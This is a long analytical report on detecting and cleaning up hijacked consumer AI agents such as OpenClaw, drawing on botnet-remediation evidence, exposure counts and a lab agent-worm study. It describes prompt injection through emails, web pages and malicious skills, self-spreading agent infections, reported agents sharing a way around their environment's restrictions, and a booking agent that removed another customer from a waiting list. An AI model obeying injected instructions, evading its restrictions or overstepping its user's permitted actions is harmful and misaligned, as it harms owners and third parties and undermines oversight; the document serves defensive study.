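# Finding and fixing hijacked consumer AI agents across a country: the evidence from botnet cleanup

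## Botnets, AI agents and the steps of a cleanup

A botnet is a group of computers that an attacker has infected with malicious software and controls together, without the owners' knowledge. Each infected machine is a bot. Criminals use botnets to send spam, steal bank details and commit advertising fraud. They also use botnets for denial-of-service attacks, in which thousands of machines flood a website with so much traffic that it stops responding. Most bots have been ordinary people's devices, at first home computers and later also routers, cameras and video recorders.

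For about twenty years governments and internet service providers (ISPs, the companies that connect households to the internet) have tried to find and clean up these machines. Livingood, Mody and O'Reirdan (2012), of the US cable company Comcast, described the job in *Recommendations for the Remediation of Bots in ISP Networks* as detecting the bot, notifying the customer and removing the infection. They warned that their techniques could not guarantee the removal of every bot. In 2026 attackers began hijacking AI agents in bulk. These are programs in which an AI model reads a person's mail, uses their accounts and runs commands for them. How far the old methods apply to agents depends on how botnets and agents are built.

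### How a botnet works: Mirai

Three young men from New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Louisiana built the Mirai botnet in the summer and autumn of 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*. The botnet was made up of wireless cameras, home routers and digital video recorders. Software on each infected device sent connection requests to random internet addresses to find other devices that accepted remote logins over Telnet, an old protocol for controlling a machine by typed commands. When a device answered, Mirai tried ten pairs of usernames and passwords drawn at random from a built-in list of 62, mostly factory settings that owners had never changed. If a pair worked, the infected device sent the new device's address and password to a server that the attackers ran. A separate program then logged in,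 identified the device's system, and installed the matching version of the malware.

Antonakakis, April and colleagues, in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, pieced this sequence together from the source code and measured how far the malware spread. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. It later settled at 200,000 to 300,000, with a peak of about 600,000. Once on a device, it shut down rival malware and deleted its own file to avoid discovery. Because the file was gone, restarting the device cleared the infection.

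Each new bot kept scanning for victims while it waited for orders from a command server, the machine an attacker uses to control a botnet. In Mirai's case, an order specified a target, a type of flood and a duration, and every bot that received it began sending traffic. On October 21, 2016, the target was Dyn, whose servers translated website names into the numeric addresses that computers use. Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter became unreachable for many people, although Bursztein, in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, thinks the attackers were really after gaming platforms. By then one of Mirai's creators had posted the code on a criminal forum, and other groups were running their own copies. Bursztein and his colleagues on the measurement study eventually counted 33 sets of command servers with no infrastructure in common, so shutting down all of Mirai would have meant shutting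 down each set separately.

A bot has to find its command server before it can take orders. The malware usually contains a domain name, such as example.com, and looks it up to learn where the server currently is. The *Reports on Malware Infections* from the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, explain how defenders use this lookup to find infected devices. Analysts take the malware apart to find its domain names, then ask the registries that administer those names to redirect them to a computer that the defenders run, called a sinkhole. The bots then contact the sinkhole, which gives them no orders and logs the time and internet address of every attempt. Since no legitimate service uses these names, an address in the log very probably belongs to an infected connection.

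The sinkhole does not remove the malware, and it works only if the attacker used a domain name. Emotet and Trickbot, two widespread families of malware, contacted their command servers by numeric address, so there was no name to redirect, and the BSI left both out of its statistics for 2019.

### What a consumer AI agent is

Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent can act as well as answer questions. NIST, the US standards agency, defines an agent system in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative AI model and the software that gives the model tools. The tools may send an email, open a web page, change a file or run a command. The model decides which tools to use, and in what order, to reach the goal the user has set.

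That discretion can have odd results even without an attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, highlighted a case reported by ABC News. An AI assistant booking gym classes for its user reserved them further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not undo the change.

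The best documented consumer agent is OpenClaw, a free program that users install themselves. By May 2026, five months after its code first appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, it had more than 360,000 stars, which visitors use to mark projects. That figure comes from *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) and measures interest, not how many people run the program. Owners talk to OpenClaw through an ordinary messaging app. According to *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a safety analysis of the program, OpenClaw runs on the owner's machine with full system access and connects to email, financial platforms and local files.

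To do all this, an agent needs credentials. It holds the passwords or access tokens for its owner's accounts, and usually an API key, a secret code that the AI company supplying its model uses to identify and bill the customer. Users can extend the agent with skills, add-ons that contain new instructions or tools and are often written by strangers. The agent keeps files about its identity, memory and skills, and loads them at every session. Unlike Mirai on an infected camera, anything an attacker writes into those files remains after a restart.

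OpenClaw is a self-hosted agent, meaning that the user installs it on a home computer or a rented server. The model usually runs elsewhere. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, lists Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini among the models that OpenClaw can call over the internet, as well as models that run on the owner's hardware. A single self-hosted agent can therefore involve several companies. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, described an OpenClaw agent that he ran on a rented server, with a Gmail account and Claude as its model. He invited the public to trick it by email into revealing a secret file. More than 6,000 messages arrived and none succeeded, but the volume triggered Google's fraud detection, and Google suspended the mail account for three days. Google could detect the unusual activity and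 stop part of it, but it had no access to the server running the agent.

A provider-run agent runs on the AI company's own servers under the user's account, so the user installs nothing. *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on one such product, a tool for building agents inside OpenAI's ChatGPT. The tool serves workplaces more than households, but in both cases the company operates the agent, knows which account it belongs to and can switch it off. The household's ISP is in a much weaker position than it was with Mirai, because it sees at most a connection between its customer and the AI company, while the agent's own traffic leaves from a data centre.

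### The six steps

The three tasks the Comcast engineers named are part of a longer sequence. A full cleanup requires deciding what counts as compromise, finding the compromised machines or agents, identifying their owners, getting the repair done, checking that it worked, and preventing recurrence.

Every later number depends on what counts as an infection. The BSI counts one "daily infection" for each combination of internet address and malware family per day, so one camera that stays infected for a month can add thirty to the total. The agency states that it cannot determine how many separate systems lie behind its figures. With Mirai it was at least clear whether a device was infected, because it either ran the malware or did not. Hijacking is harder to define for an agent, which can come under an attacker's influence merely by reading something. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*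 (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes attackers who hide instructions in a phishing email so that an agent watching the inbox will download malware. Defenders could count the agent as hijacked when the email arrives, when the agent obeys, or only if the attacker keeps control afterwards, and those who choose differently will report very different totals.

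The next step is detection, and no single signal is enough. Livingood and colleagues listed sinkhole logs, spam complaints, unusual traffic and lists of suspect addresses from other organisations, and advised ISPs to combine several of these before concluding that a customer had a bot. They also noted a conflict between certainty and speed, because a bot can do damage while analysts are still confirming that it exists. Agents add a further difficulty, because an attacker working through one uses its identity and permissions, and the Australian guidance warns that the resulting logs look legitimate.

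Cleanup requires tracing each suspicious address to a person. CERT-Bund, the BSI's incident response team, receives sinkhole logs every day and matches each address to the network operator that controls it. It can't identify the customer, because many ISPs assign addresses temporarily and only the ISP knows who was using one at a given moment. Livingood and colleagues therefore recommended that ISPs keep these records long enough to trace an infection, but no longer, to protect customers' privacy. The records identify a household but not which device has the problem, because everything behind a home router usually shares one address. For a self-hosted agent on a rented server, the address leads to the hosting company instead. For a provider-run agent, the AI company already has the user's account and doesn't need an address.

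Repair usually depends on the device's owner, who never asked to take part in the cleanup but must receive a warning, believe it, and then manage the repair. Warning emails end up in spam folders, and criminals send fake warnings in the ISP's name, so people have good reason to distrust real ones. The repair can be technically difficult too. Livingood and colleagues wrote that erasing the machine and reinstalling everything was in general the only way to be sure of removing some sophisticated malware, and that this may be beyond the average user. ISPs can also use other methods, chiefly restricting a customer's connection until the customer deals with the problem, and researchers have since compared such methods in trials with Mirai-infected households.

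Cleaning up a hijacked agent can require a step that Mirai's victims did not face. If the attacker has copied the agent's keys or tokens, deleting the agent does not stop the attacker from using them elsewhere. The owner, or the company that issued those credentials, has to cancel them.

A device that disappears from the sinkhole's log has not necessarily been cleaned. A Mirai-infected camera that stopped contacting the sinkhole might have a new password, but it might also have a new IP address or be unplugged. Some infections also disappear without any warning to the owner, and a power cut was enough to remove Mirai. Counting all of these cases as successes overstates the effect of the warnings. The usual remedy is to compare warned owners with similar owners who received no warning. An ISP that restricts a connection must also decide when to lift the restriction. It can scan the device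 for malware or take the customer's word, but if several devices share one IP address, it may be unable to tell whether all of them are clean.

Removing an infection does not prevent another, and Livingood and colleagues explicitly left prevention out of their recommendations. *Botnets*, a 2011 study by Plohmann, Gerhards-Padilla and Leder for the European Union's network security agency, treated reducing existing infections and preventing new ones as separate goals. Mirai shows why both are necessary. Restarting a camera removed the malware but left the factory password in place, so the next bot to scan that address could reinfect the camera. The equivalent for an agent would be deleting a malicious skill and then installing another from the same marketplace. This is a realistic risk, because the BSI found malware in numerous OpenClaw skills and advised that only IT professionals use the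 program, according to osna.fm's *BSI Issues AI‑Agent Security Guidelines*.

A loss at any step limits every later step. If defenders find only half of the infected machines, perfect warnings and repairs still leave the other half infected. If the ISP can identify only some of the owners, the rest will never hear about the problem. Several moderate losses can leave a cleanup with a small result even though no single step looks like a failure. For the same reason, the success rate of one step means little without the number of machines that reached it.

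Some repairs skip some of the cleanup steps. A manufacturer that can update all its cameras over the internet can repair them without a defender finding each device or an ISP identifying its owner. An AI company may be able to do the same for agents on its own servers, where it can change the software for every account at once. It has less control over self-hosted agents. It can refuse service to an API key, but it cannot remove a malicious skill from the owner's laptop, and if the agent uses a local model, the company may not know the agent exists.

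With home computers, ISPs could do much of the cleanup work. Plohmann and colleagues wanted ISPs to have stronger incentives to do it because they sit between the customer and the internet. With agents, the same powers are spread among ISPs, hosting firms, AI companies and the services where an agent holds accounts. Governments can compel or assist some of these more easily than others. The question is which of the six steps governments, ISPs and AI companies can carry out for hijacked agents, and what share of the agents would still be hijacked at the end.

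## What counts as a hijacked AI agent

Most published figures on at-risk AI agents count those that an attacker could reach or could take over. A cleanup needs the number that attackers have taken over. That number is much harder to get, and reports in 2026 often use one of the other two instead.

An agent is exposed if strangers can reach it from the internet, which usually means they can open its control page, the web page where the owner gives orders and changes settings. It is vulnerable if a known attack would work on it, for example because it runs an old version with a published flaw. It is hijacked if, without the owner's consent, an attacker is influencing what it does or holds its keys and can act in its place.

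An agent can be exposed, vulnerable or hijacked without being the other two. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a January 2026 count by the internet-scanning company Censys, found that most exposed agents still required a secret token before anyone could use them. IBM described a flaw called ClawJacked that let a malicious website take over an OpenClaw agent running on the visitor's own computer, even if the agent was not exposed. OpenClaw fixed it on February 26. An agent can also be hijacked without being exposed or having a flaw in its program, since an up-to-date agent on a laptop can still read an email with hidden instructions, and its owner can still install a malicious skill.

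The total depends heavily on the term used. In August 2026, *ASTELD* reported more than 500,000 internet-facing OpenClaw agents, more than 30,000 with material security risks and more than 15,000 that were directly exploitable. The first figure is about 33 times the last, and none of the three is a count of hijacked agents. Cawley (2026), in *Top AI tools such as OpenClaw and Github Copilot can be hijacked*, also describes vulnerability, reporting that nine popular AI platforms were susceptible to an attack that exploits models' tendency to make things up, and that attackers could use it to build a botnet.

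### Where a hijack resides

Mirai compromised a camera with a program running in its memory. A hijacked agent can be compromised in several places, some outside the owner's computer. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) describes a plausible attack that starts with a malicious skill, moves on to the agent's saved tokens and instructions, and ends with changes such as a new scheduled task or a permanently approved tool. Microsoft's security researchers expected attackers to care less about planting malware than about keeping control of the agent.

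The table lists five places where a hijack can reside and the effect of the three fixes an owner is most likely to try. "Update" and "reinstall" refer to the agent program, not to the whole computer.

| Where the hijack resides | Does a restart remove it? | Does an update remove it? | Does a reinstall remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware on the computer | Usually not | No | No; the owner has to clean or erase the computer |
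| Malicious skill | No | Not unless the update blocks that skill | Only if the owner does not bring the skill back |
| Stolen keys or session tokens | No | No | No; someone has to cancel them |
| Altered memory, settings or schedule | No | No | Only if the owner's saved files go too |
| Injected instruction in the current session | Yes | Yes, if it restarts the agent | Yes |

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory attack on OpenClaw, provides the best evidence on altered settings. The researchers got malicious instructions into the agent's main instruction file, then restarted the agent five times. The instructions were still there in all 90 trials, and the agent never corrected the file on its own. OpenClaw treats this file as authoritative, so the attacker's text takes effect again after each restart.

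A reinstall can fail to remove a hijack because people restore their backups. OpenClaw keeps its working files in one folder, which Microsoft recommends backing up because it leaves out the credentials. But that folder also holds the instruction file that Zhang and colleagues altered, so restoring a copy made after the hijack brings the hijack back. Restoring a backup of the whole OpenClaw directory also restores the old tokens, which Microsoft warns against when an attacker may have them.

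Stolen keys compromise the accounts, and the agent itself may be clean, but a cleanup has to count this case too. Like stolen keys, the permissions that an owner grants an app to use a mail or calendar account can outlast the agent. Microsoft lists new permissions of this kind among the ways attackers keep control. The mail company holds the record of the permission, so the permission stays in force even if the owner erases the laptop.

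The injected instruction is the mildest of the five. It ends with the session unless the agent has written it into memory or encounters it again, for example in a poisoned email still in the inbox.

One attack can occupy several of these places at once. A skill may install malware that then copies the keys, and removing the skill doesn't remove the malware or stop the attacker from using the keys. Microsoft advises running the agent on a separate physical or virtual machine, treating that machine as disposable, and rebuilding it immediately if the agent behaves oddly. This is reasonable for a company, but a household that runs the agent on the family laptop would have to erase the laptop.

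### How many OpenClaw agents were exposed

OpenClaw was first called Clawdbot. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, renamed it Moltbot on January 27, 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and it became OpenClaw by the end of that week. During the same week, the number of exposed agents visible to Censys rose from about 1,000 to 21,639. Censys got the later figure, dated January 31, by searching for control pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", so it would have missed any copy that already showed the name OpenClaw.

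SecurityScorecard, a company that rates other companies' security, soon had higher numbers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on February 9 that the company had found 28,663 internet addresses with exposed control pages, 12,812 of them open to remote takeover. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype*, which drew on a live count, gave 42,900 addresses and 15,200 vulnerable agents. On February 12, Constantinescu (2026) reported that the company's latest total was more than 135,000 exposed OpenClaw agents.

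Some of this growth was real. In SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, Jeremy Turner, the company's vice president of threat intelligence, explained that exposure normally peaks at the first scan and then falls as people patch, but here new users were arriving faster than old ones secured their agents. Some of the growth, however, came from a change of method. SecurityScorecard wrote that the count rose from 24,034 to 40,214 in a day, but the first number came from a search for page titles and the second from a search for the program's browser-tab icon. At the end of that day, 23,505 had a working control page, slightly fewer than at the start.

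The two companies also disagree about whose fault the exposure was. According to Censys, OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so an agent is exposed only if its owner opened it up. SecurityScorecard found that OpenClaw accepts connections from the whole internet by default. If SecurityScorecard is right, many of these owners never chose to expose their agents and would be surprised by a warning.

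By March 31 the total had apparently fallen by half. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), a security practitioner's blog post, reported 63,070 live agents in Censys data, compared with 135,000 in February. The two figures come from different companies, so the size of the drop is uncertain, though some fall is plausible after weeks of alarming coverage. The post also points out that when an owner closes the port, the numbered channel through which outsiders reach a program, the agent drops out of the count but any malicious skill stays on the machine.

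In May the numbers seemed to rise again. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026), a report on four newly found flaws, cited about 65,000 exposed agents from Shodan and about 180,000 from ZoomEye, two search engines for internet-connected machines. Adding the two figures to get 245,000 would double-count any server that appears in both. ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft* took the better approach of treating them as the two ends of a range.

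### Why the counts differ

Counts of exposed OpenClaw agents differ most when searchers use different signs to identify OpenClaw. *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups* (Cheek, 2026) gives more than 30,000 exposed agents in one paragraph and over 312,000 in another. The larger figure is the number of machines with OpenClaw's usual port open, but other programs use that port too, so it is a poor measure of how many agents were exposed.

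The count also depends on the period it covers. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, observed more than 30,000 agents between January 27 and February 8, while Censys' figure was for a single date. A total over thirteen days includes agents that were online for only an afternoon, and it can count a server more than once if its address changes.

Removing duplicates can shrink a count drastically. SecurityScorecard's icon search produced over 40,000 matches, from which the company extracted 4,574 unique addresses that it could assign to a network. Even the smaller number is doubtful, because the company's own breakdown by hosting firm adds up to more than 7,000. Its summary gives 42,900 unique addresses, and the page does not explain why this differs from 4,574.

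Search engines also list machines that have since gone offline. Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Censys*, looked up 10,000 random internet addresses in several engines in 2024 and then checked whether the listed services still answered. For Censys 92% did, for Shodan 68% and for ZoomEye 10%. Applied to the May figures, these rates would leave about 44,000 live agents from Shodan and 18,000 from ZoomEye, which reverses their order. I would not lean on that calculation, because

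Censys staff ran the test on their competitors, and some of ZoomEye's entries were more than three years old, while no OpenClaw entry in May could have been older than about six months. Still, the test suggests that the 180,000 figure is too high.

Nobody knows how many agents there are in total, either. Zhang and colleagues took a figure of more than 40,000 active agents from the project's own usage reports in April, which is fewer than the 63,070 that CyberDesserts had found exposed on 31 March. Many copies probably do not report back. The exposure counts are also less useful to a country trying to protect households, because they mostly show rented servers. About half of the 63,070 ran on the cloud services of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. An agent on a laptop behind a home router normally does not appear in these scans.

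SecurityScorecard linked 53,300 exposed agents to "prior breach activity", more than the 42,900 addresses it had found, but this is not a count of hijacked agents. SecurityScorecard explains the link as either earlier malicious activity in the hosting environment or the hosting organisation's appearance in records of past data breaches. Both describe the host's history, so the figure would include a new agent on a server with a bad past and miss an agent hijacked yesterday on a clean server.

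### Malicious skills and confirmed hijacks

Koi, a security company, scanned ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills, and found 341 malicious skills among 2,857. According to an update to Koi's *ClawHavoc*, the marketplace had grown to over 10,700 skills by February 16, 824 of them malicious. The malicious share fell from about 12% to about 8%, but the number more than doubled. Some of the new malicious skills posed as security scanners.

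According to Cheek, such skills imitated cryptocurrency tools and other useful programs, and their instructions told the user to first run a command that installed password-stealing software. Anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish on ClawHub, and no one reviewed the code. The problem continued after the first wave. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more of these skills, including two that stole data from Macs.

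Koi's number sometimes appears beside a larger one from Cisco. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites Cisco's finding that 26% of about 31,000 skills had at least one vulnerability. A vulnerable skill is one that an attacker could abuse, and its author may be honest. The number of malicious skills also doesn't measure the number of victims, because a skill can't hijack anyone's agent unless someone installs it.

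There is evidence of actual hijacks, but no count of the owners affected. Cheek, who works for the threat-monitoring company Flare, reported confirmed cases of attackers stealing API keys, intercepting messages and installing password-stealing software, beginning within 72 hours of OpenClaw's surge in popularity.

The strongest claim is that attackers assembled hijacked agents into a botnet. Turner had called this a safe prediction in February, and DataDome's *How Threat Actors Turned OpenClaw Into a Scraping Botnet* later reported that it had happened. DataDome, which sells protection against automated traffic, used internet-scanning services to find servers with OpenClaw's fingerprint, then looked for them in the traffic reaching its customers' websites. It found such servers around the world, most often at the hosting company DigitalOcean, copying prices and listings from travel and retail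 sites. Some also tried to break into customer accounts or commit payment fraud.

This shows that servers running OpenClaw sent hostile traffic, but not that anyone had hijacked them. DataDome observes that an OpenClaw server is cheap and quick to set up, which attracts attackers who want disposable machines. An attacker who rents a server and installs the program would leave the same traces. The report gives no count of hijacked agents and no test for telling them from agents that attackers own.

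Some attackers run their own agents. The DFIR Report's *Bissa scanner exposed* (2026), an investigation of a criminal operation that broke into systems in bulk, found OpenClaw logs among the operator's files. A botnet with an AI agent at its centre appeared in September. ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) describes how it broke into servers through Docker, a widely used system for running packaged software, and spread from there to other machines. The Hacker News' *Carbonato Botnet Compromises Docker Hosts to Deploy Telegram-Controlled Hermes AI Agent* (2026) reports that the attackers then installed an agent called Hermes and gave it orders through the messaging app Telegram. The servers' owners had no agents of their own, so the attackers hijacked only the servers. Including Carbonato's machines in a national count would therefore add hijacked servers, which defenders already know how to clean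 up, rather than hijacked agents.

The public record shows that tens of thousands of OpenClaw agents were exposed at any one time, thousands of them were probably vulnerable, and attackers hijacked some. No published source gives the number hijacked.

### ClawWorm: spread without a command server

Zhang and colleagues set out to show that a hijack could spread directly from agent to agent, which would leave defenders no command server to seize. Their paper first appeared as ClawWorm, and *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) still cites it by that name.

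Researchers ran several unmodified copies of OpenClaw on one machine, connected only by a simulated chat channel. One agent began the trial already infected. It tried to get a second agent to copy malicious instructions into its settings by sending a link to a web page, recommending a skill, or asking directly in a message. The instructions made the agent do something harmful each time it started, such as collecting information about its computer or fetching new orders from a web address, and pass the infection on in ordinary conversation. The attacker did nothing after the first infection, and the infected agent could make up to three attempts.

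A trial counted as a success only if the second agent altered its own settings, carried out the harmful action after a restart, and then tried to infect others when given a routine request. Of the 2,250 trials with five AI models, 63% succeeded. The success rate was 82% for attacks through skills, 55% through direct messages and 51% through web pages. It varied about as much by model, from 84% for Minimax-M2.5 to 40% for Kimi-K2.5.

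In separate trials the researchers followed the infection from agent to agent for up to five steps. It travelled 4.8 steps on average through skills, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. It spread least far through messages because each agent rewrote the text in its own words, which made the instructions vaguer each time.

This result is encouraging for defenders, though the paper does not dwell on the point. The two routes that spread the infection furthest depend on a central web page or marketplace listing, which the company hosting it can take down. Only direct messages need no central point. But removing the page or the skill would not fix agents whose settings had already changed, and those agents could still switch to messages if the attacker had planned for it.

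An agent can be hijacked without doing its owner any visible harm. When the researchers in the experiment barred the agents from running unapproved commands, the harmful action stopped completely, but 75% of the agents still altered their settings and 70% still tried to infect others. Anyone who looks only for damage will miss such agents. Confining all the agent's tools to a sealed-off environment stopped the infection entirely. OpenClaw already includes this option, but it was not switched on in any of 50 configuration files on GitHub that people had used for real agents.

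Zhang and colleagues then estimated how an outbreak would develop among 40,000 agents if each met five others per round of contact. Even if owners cleaned half of the infected agents every round, between 37% and 58% of agents would remain infected, depending on the model, because cleaned agents could be reinfected. With the same cleaning but one contact per round, the outbreak would die out at the average success rate. The contact rate is an assumption, and very little is known about how often consumer agents talk to strangers' agents. Many may never do so.

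The paper gives other reasons to expect slower spread outside the laboratory. Real chat channels are full of other messages, people may notice a strange request, and some owners change the default settings. The study also tested no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Irarrázaval's agent, which ran on Claude, resisted the attacks in its public trial, but those emails sought a secret file and did not try to change the agent's settings. The 63% result is best read as showing that the attack is possible with some widely used models.

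### Hard cases

Suppose an agent is comparing prices, and hidden text on one web page makes it recommend a particular shop. By the definition above, it is hijacked for those few minutes because a stranger is steering it. If it has saved nothing and sent no keys to anyone, it stops being hijacked when the session closes, and there is nothing to clean up. Anyone reporting a count should therefore state whether it covers a moment or a period. Such brief episodes might affect a large share of all agents over a year, even if hardly any are hijacked at a given time. A cleanup should be planned around the number hijacked at a given time, plus those whose keys an attacker still holds. Receiving a malicious instruction is not enough to make an agent hijacked, since by that standard Irarrázaval's agent would have been hijacked thousands of times.

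An owner who knowingly installs a malicious skill is harder to classify, because they may not know what the skill does. The people who followed the instructions in Cheek's examples knew they were installing a skill and running a command, but not that it would steal their passwords, so their agents were hijacked. If an owner accepts payment for letting a skill use the agent to copy data from shopping sites, the agent has not been hijacked, even if the shops receive exactly the same traffic. Warning that owner would be useless, because they already know. An ISP or hosting company might still want to stop the traffic, but it would be dealing with a customer who is misusing the service. The two kinds of agent may look identical from outside, and some of DataDome's servers could have been either kind.

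The definition also excludes agents that misbehave on their own. The assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list in August was acting for its user. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) made the incident sound like an attack in its headline and presented it as the latest case of an agent "going rogue". A more difficult example came a month later, when *Thousands of OpenAI Agents Quietly Turned an Abandoned Wiki Into Their Coordination* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used a German wiki to coordinate a timed task and share a way around the restrictions on their own environment.

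To the wiki's administrator, this would have looked much like a botnet, with many machines reading shared instructions from one public page. But the agents had written the instructions themselves, and no attacker was steering them. There were no stolen keys to cancel or owners to warn, and it was up to the company running the agents to fix the problem. The same traffic would have been a hijack if an outsider had edited the page and the agents had obeyed. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing who wrote the instructions, which a log of internet addresses does not record.

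## How hijacked machines and agents are found

Defenders rarely get to look inside a home device, so they have to infer an infection from what the device sends over the internet or how it responds when they contact it. They have mainly used four methods against botnets, and each finds a different part of the infected population.

### Four outside views

A scanner contacts large numbers of internet addresses and records which services answer. Censys scans the whole internet, and Japan's NOTICE programme scans that country's addresses for devices with easily guessed passwords. Scans find exposed machines and sometimes vulnerable ones, but they seldom show whether an attacker has got in. Shadowserver's *CRITICAL* (2021) describes one of the lists that the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation, sends to network operators every day. For some flaws, the scanner reads only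 the software's version or build date and marks everything older than the fix as vulnerable, so some entries are wrong. Shadowserver advises anyone on the list to check for signs of compromise themselves.

A honeypot is a decoy that imitates a vulnerable device and records attempts to break into it. Because Mirai bots constantly attack other devices, an address that attacks a honeypot probably has an infected device behind it. Honeypots miss malware that doesn't spread by attacking arbitrary devices.

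A darknet is a range of addresses that no machine uses. Its operator records whatever traffic arrives, most of which comes from programs trying addresses at random. Mirai is easy to pick out because it sets the sequence number in each connection request to the address it is contacting. That number is normally random, with over four billion possible values. Because a darknet does not reply, it cannot show what the bot would have done next.

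Sinkholes, which log the bots that look for their command server, produce very few false positives but a lot of data. In the second half of 2019 the BSI's response team received 17 billion sinkhole records, which it reduced to 3.8 million daily infections. A sinkhole also covers only the botnet whose domain names the defenders have taken over.

In *Documentation of botnet metrics methodology and development* (2015), written for a European anti-botnet project, Moura, Kolhrausch and colleagues described a trade-off between accuracy and representativeness in botnet data. Honeypots and similar traps cover many botnets at once but produce some errors, while data from inside a botnet, such as a sinkhole log, are accurate but cover only one botnet out of hundreds. They concluded that no authoritative source existed for the total number of infected machines.

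### Three feeds at one ISP

In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues measured how much these sources differ. From June 2017 to April 2018, they tracked Mirai in the network of a European ISP with several million customers, using a darknet of about 300,000 addresses, a honeypot spread over 738 addresses, and the daily Shadowserver list, which draws on both sinkholes and honeypots.

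The darknet recorded about 150 infected addresses a day among the ISP's home customers. The honeypot and the Shadowserver list each recorded about a tenth as many. The ISP acted only on the Shadowserver list, so on a typical day it knew of roughly 15 infected connections out of at least 150.

Much of the gap arises because the darknet had about 400 times as many addresses as the honeypot, so a bot scanning at random would hit it about 400 times as often. The feeds also caught different bots. Of the 512 ISP addresses the honeypot recorded over the whole study, 231 were not on the Shadowserver list.

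A list that includes a tenth of bots each day will include more than a tenth over time, because a bot it misses today may appear on it tomorrow. If every bot had an independent one-in-ten chance of being listed each day, the list would include about half of them within a week and 96% within a month. Those figures are probably too high, because a bot that attacks a service the honeypots do not imitate will stay off the list however long it runs, and a Mirai infection that ends when somebody restarts the camera may be gone before anyone reports it.

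Mirai was also about as easy to detect as a botnet can be, because every infected device kept contacting random internet addresses, which a hijacked agent doesn't need to do.

### Why addresses miscount machines

All four methods identify internet addresses rather than individual machines. Suppose two ISPs each have 100 customers, each with one infected camera, and the cameras stay infected for 30 days. ISP A gives each customer a new address every day. ISP B never changes its addresses but has 20 customers share each one, as some providers do because addresses are scarce. Assuming no address at ISP A comes up twice, a sinkhole that catches every camera every day would log the following.

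| | Infected cameras | Addresses on one day | Addresses in 30 days | Daily infections, as the BSI counts them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISP A | 100 | 100 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| ISP B | 100 | 5 | 5 | 150 |

Over the month, ISP A appears to have 600 times as many infections as ISP B, although both have the same number. Counting one day at a time corrects the figure for ISP A but not for ISP B, and it misses any camera that was off that day.

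Moura and colleagues tried to correct for changing addresses by measuring how long customers of different ISPs keep theirs. They checked the method against records covering a million addresses, and it captured up to 78% of customers' sessions and 65% of the time those sessions lasted. An analyst who knows how often an ISP changes addresses can scale down that ISP's monthly total. Shared addresses are harder to correct for, because one infected camera behind an address can look the same in the log as twenty.

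The size of the error varies widely. At the ISP that Çetin and colleagues studied, addresses hardly ever changed, and the 349 they followed belonged to 343 customers. For OpenClaw, counting addresses would instead have undercounted the agents. In February 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported 40,214 agents on 28,663 addresses, or about 1.4 per address.

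An IP address can also implicate the wrong person if it has been reassigned. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a public warning of December 5, lists addresses from which attackers had run AI hacking tools. The FBI asks organisations to investigate before blocking them, because cloud companies reassign addresses and the current user may be harmless. An ISP that looks up last week's address in today's customer records could likewise warn a household whose devices have not been hijacked.

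### Who could see a hijacked agent

The earlier section listed five places where an agent hijack can reside. The table below shows which of these places each outside party could detect a hijack in, for a self-hosted agent, using the data that party normally receives. The table is an inference from how agents work, since nobody has measured this, and it does not account for legal limits on what each party may read.

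| | Malware on the computer | Malicious skill | Stolen keys or tokens | Altered memory, settings or schedule | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet scanner | Rarely | No | No | No | No |
| Household's ISP | If it contacts a known bad server | If it contacts a known bad server | No | No | No |
| Hosting firm | If it inspects the server | If it inspects the server | No | If it inspects the server | Rarely |
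| Model company | Rarely | Often | Only its own keys | Often | Often |
| Skill marketplace | No | In the copy it distributes | No | No | No |
| Websites and account services | Rarely | Rarely | Tokens for their own service | No | On their own pages |

Scanners do worst, because they detect only agents exposed to the internet. *ASTELD* attributes much of OpenClaw's exposure to Docker setup mistakes, installation on cloud servers, and owners who chose to open the agent to the internet. Censys notes that OpenClaw's documentation recommends an encrypted private connection for remote access. Agents whose owners follow that advice do not appear in scans, even if hijacked.

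Decoy agents have the same limitation. *OpenClaw Dashboard (Global)* (2026) reports that a honeypot imitating an OpenClaw control page received 42 contacts, all generic probes, from eight sources on May 24. Such a decoy can show who is looking for agents to attack, but it would find a hijacked agent only if the attacker used that agent to look for others.

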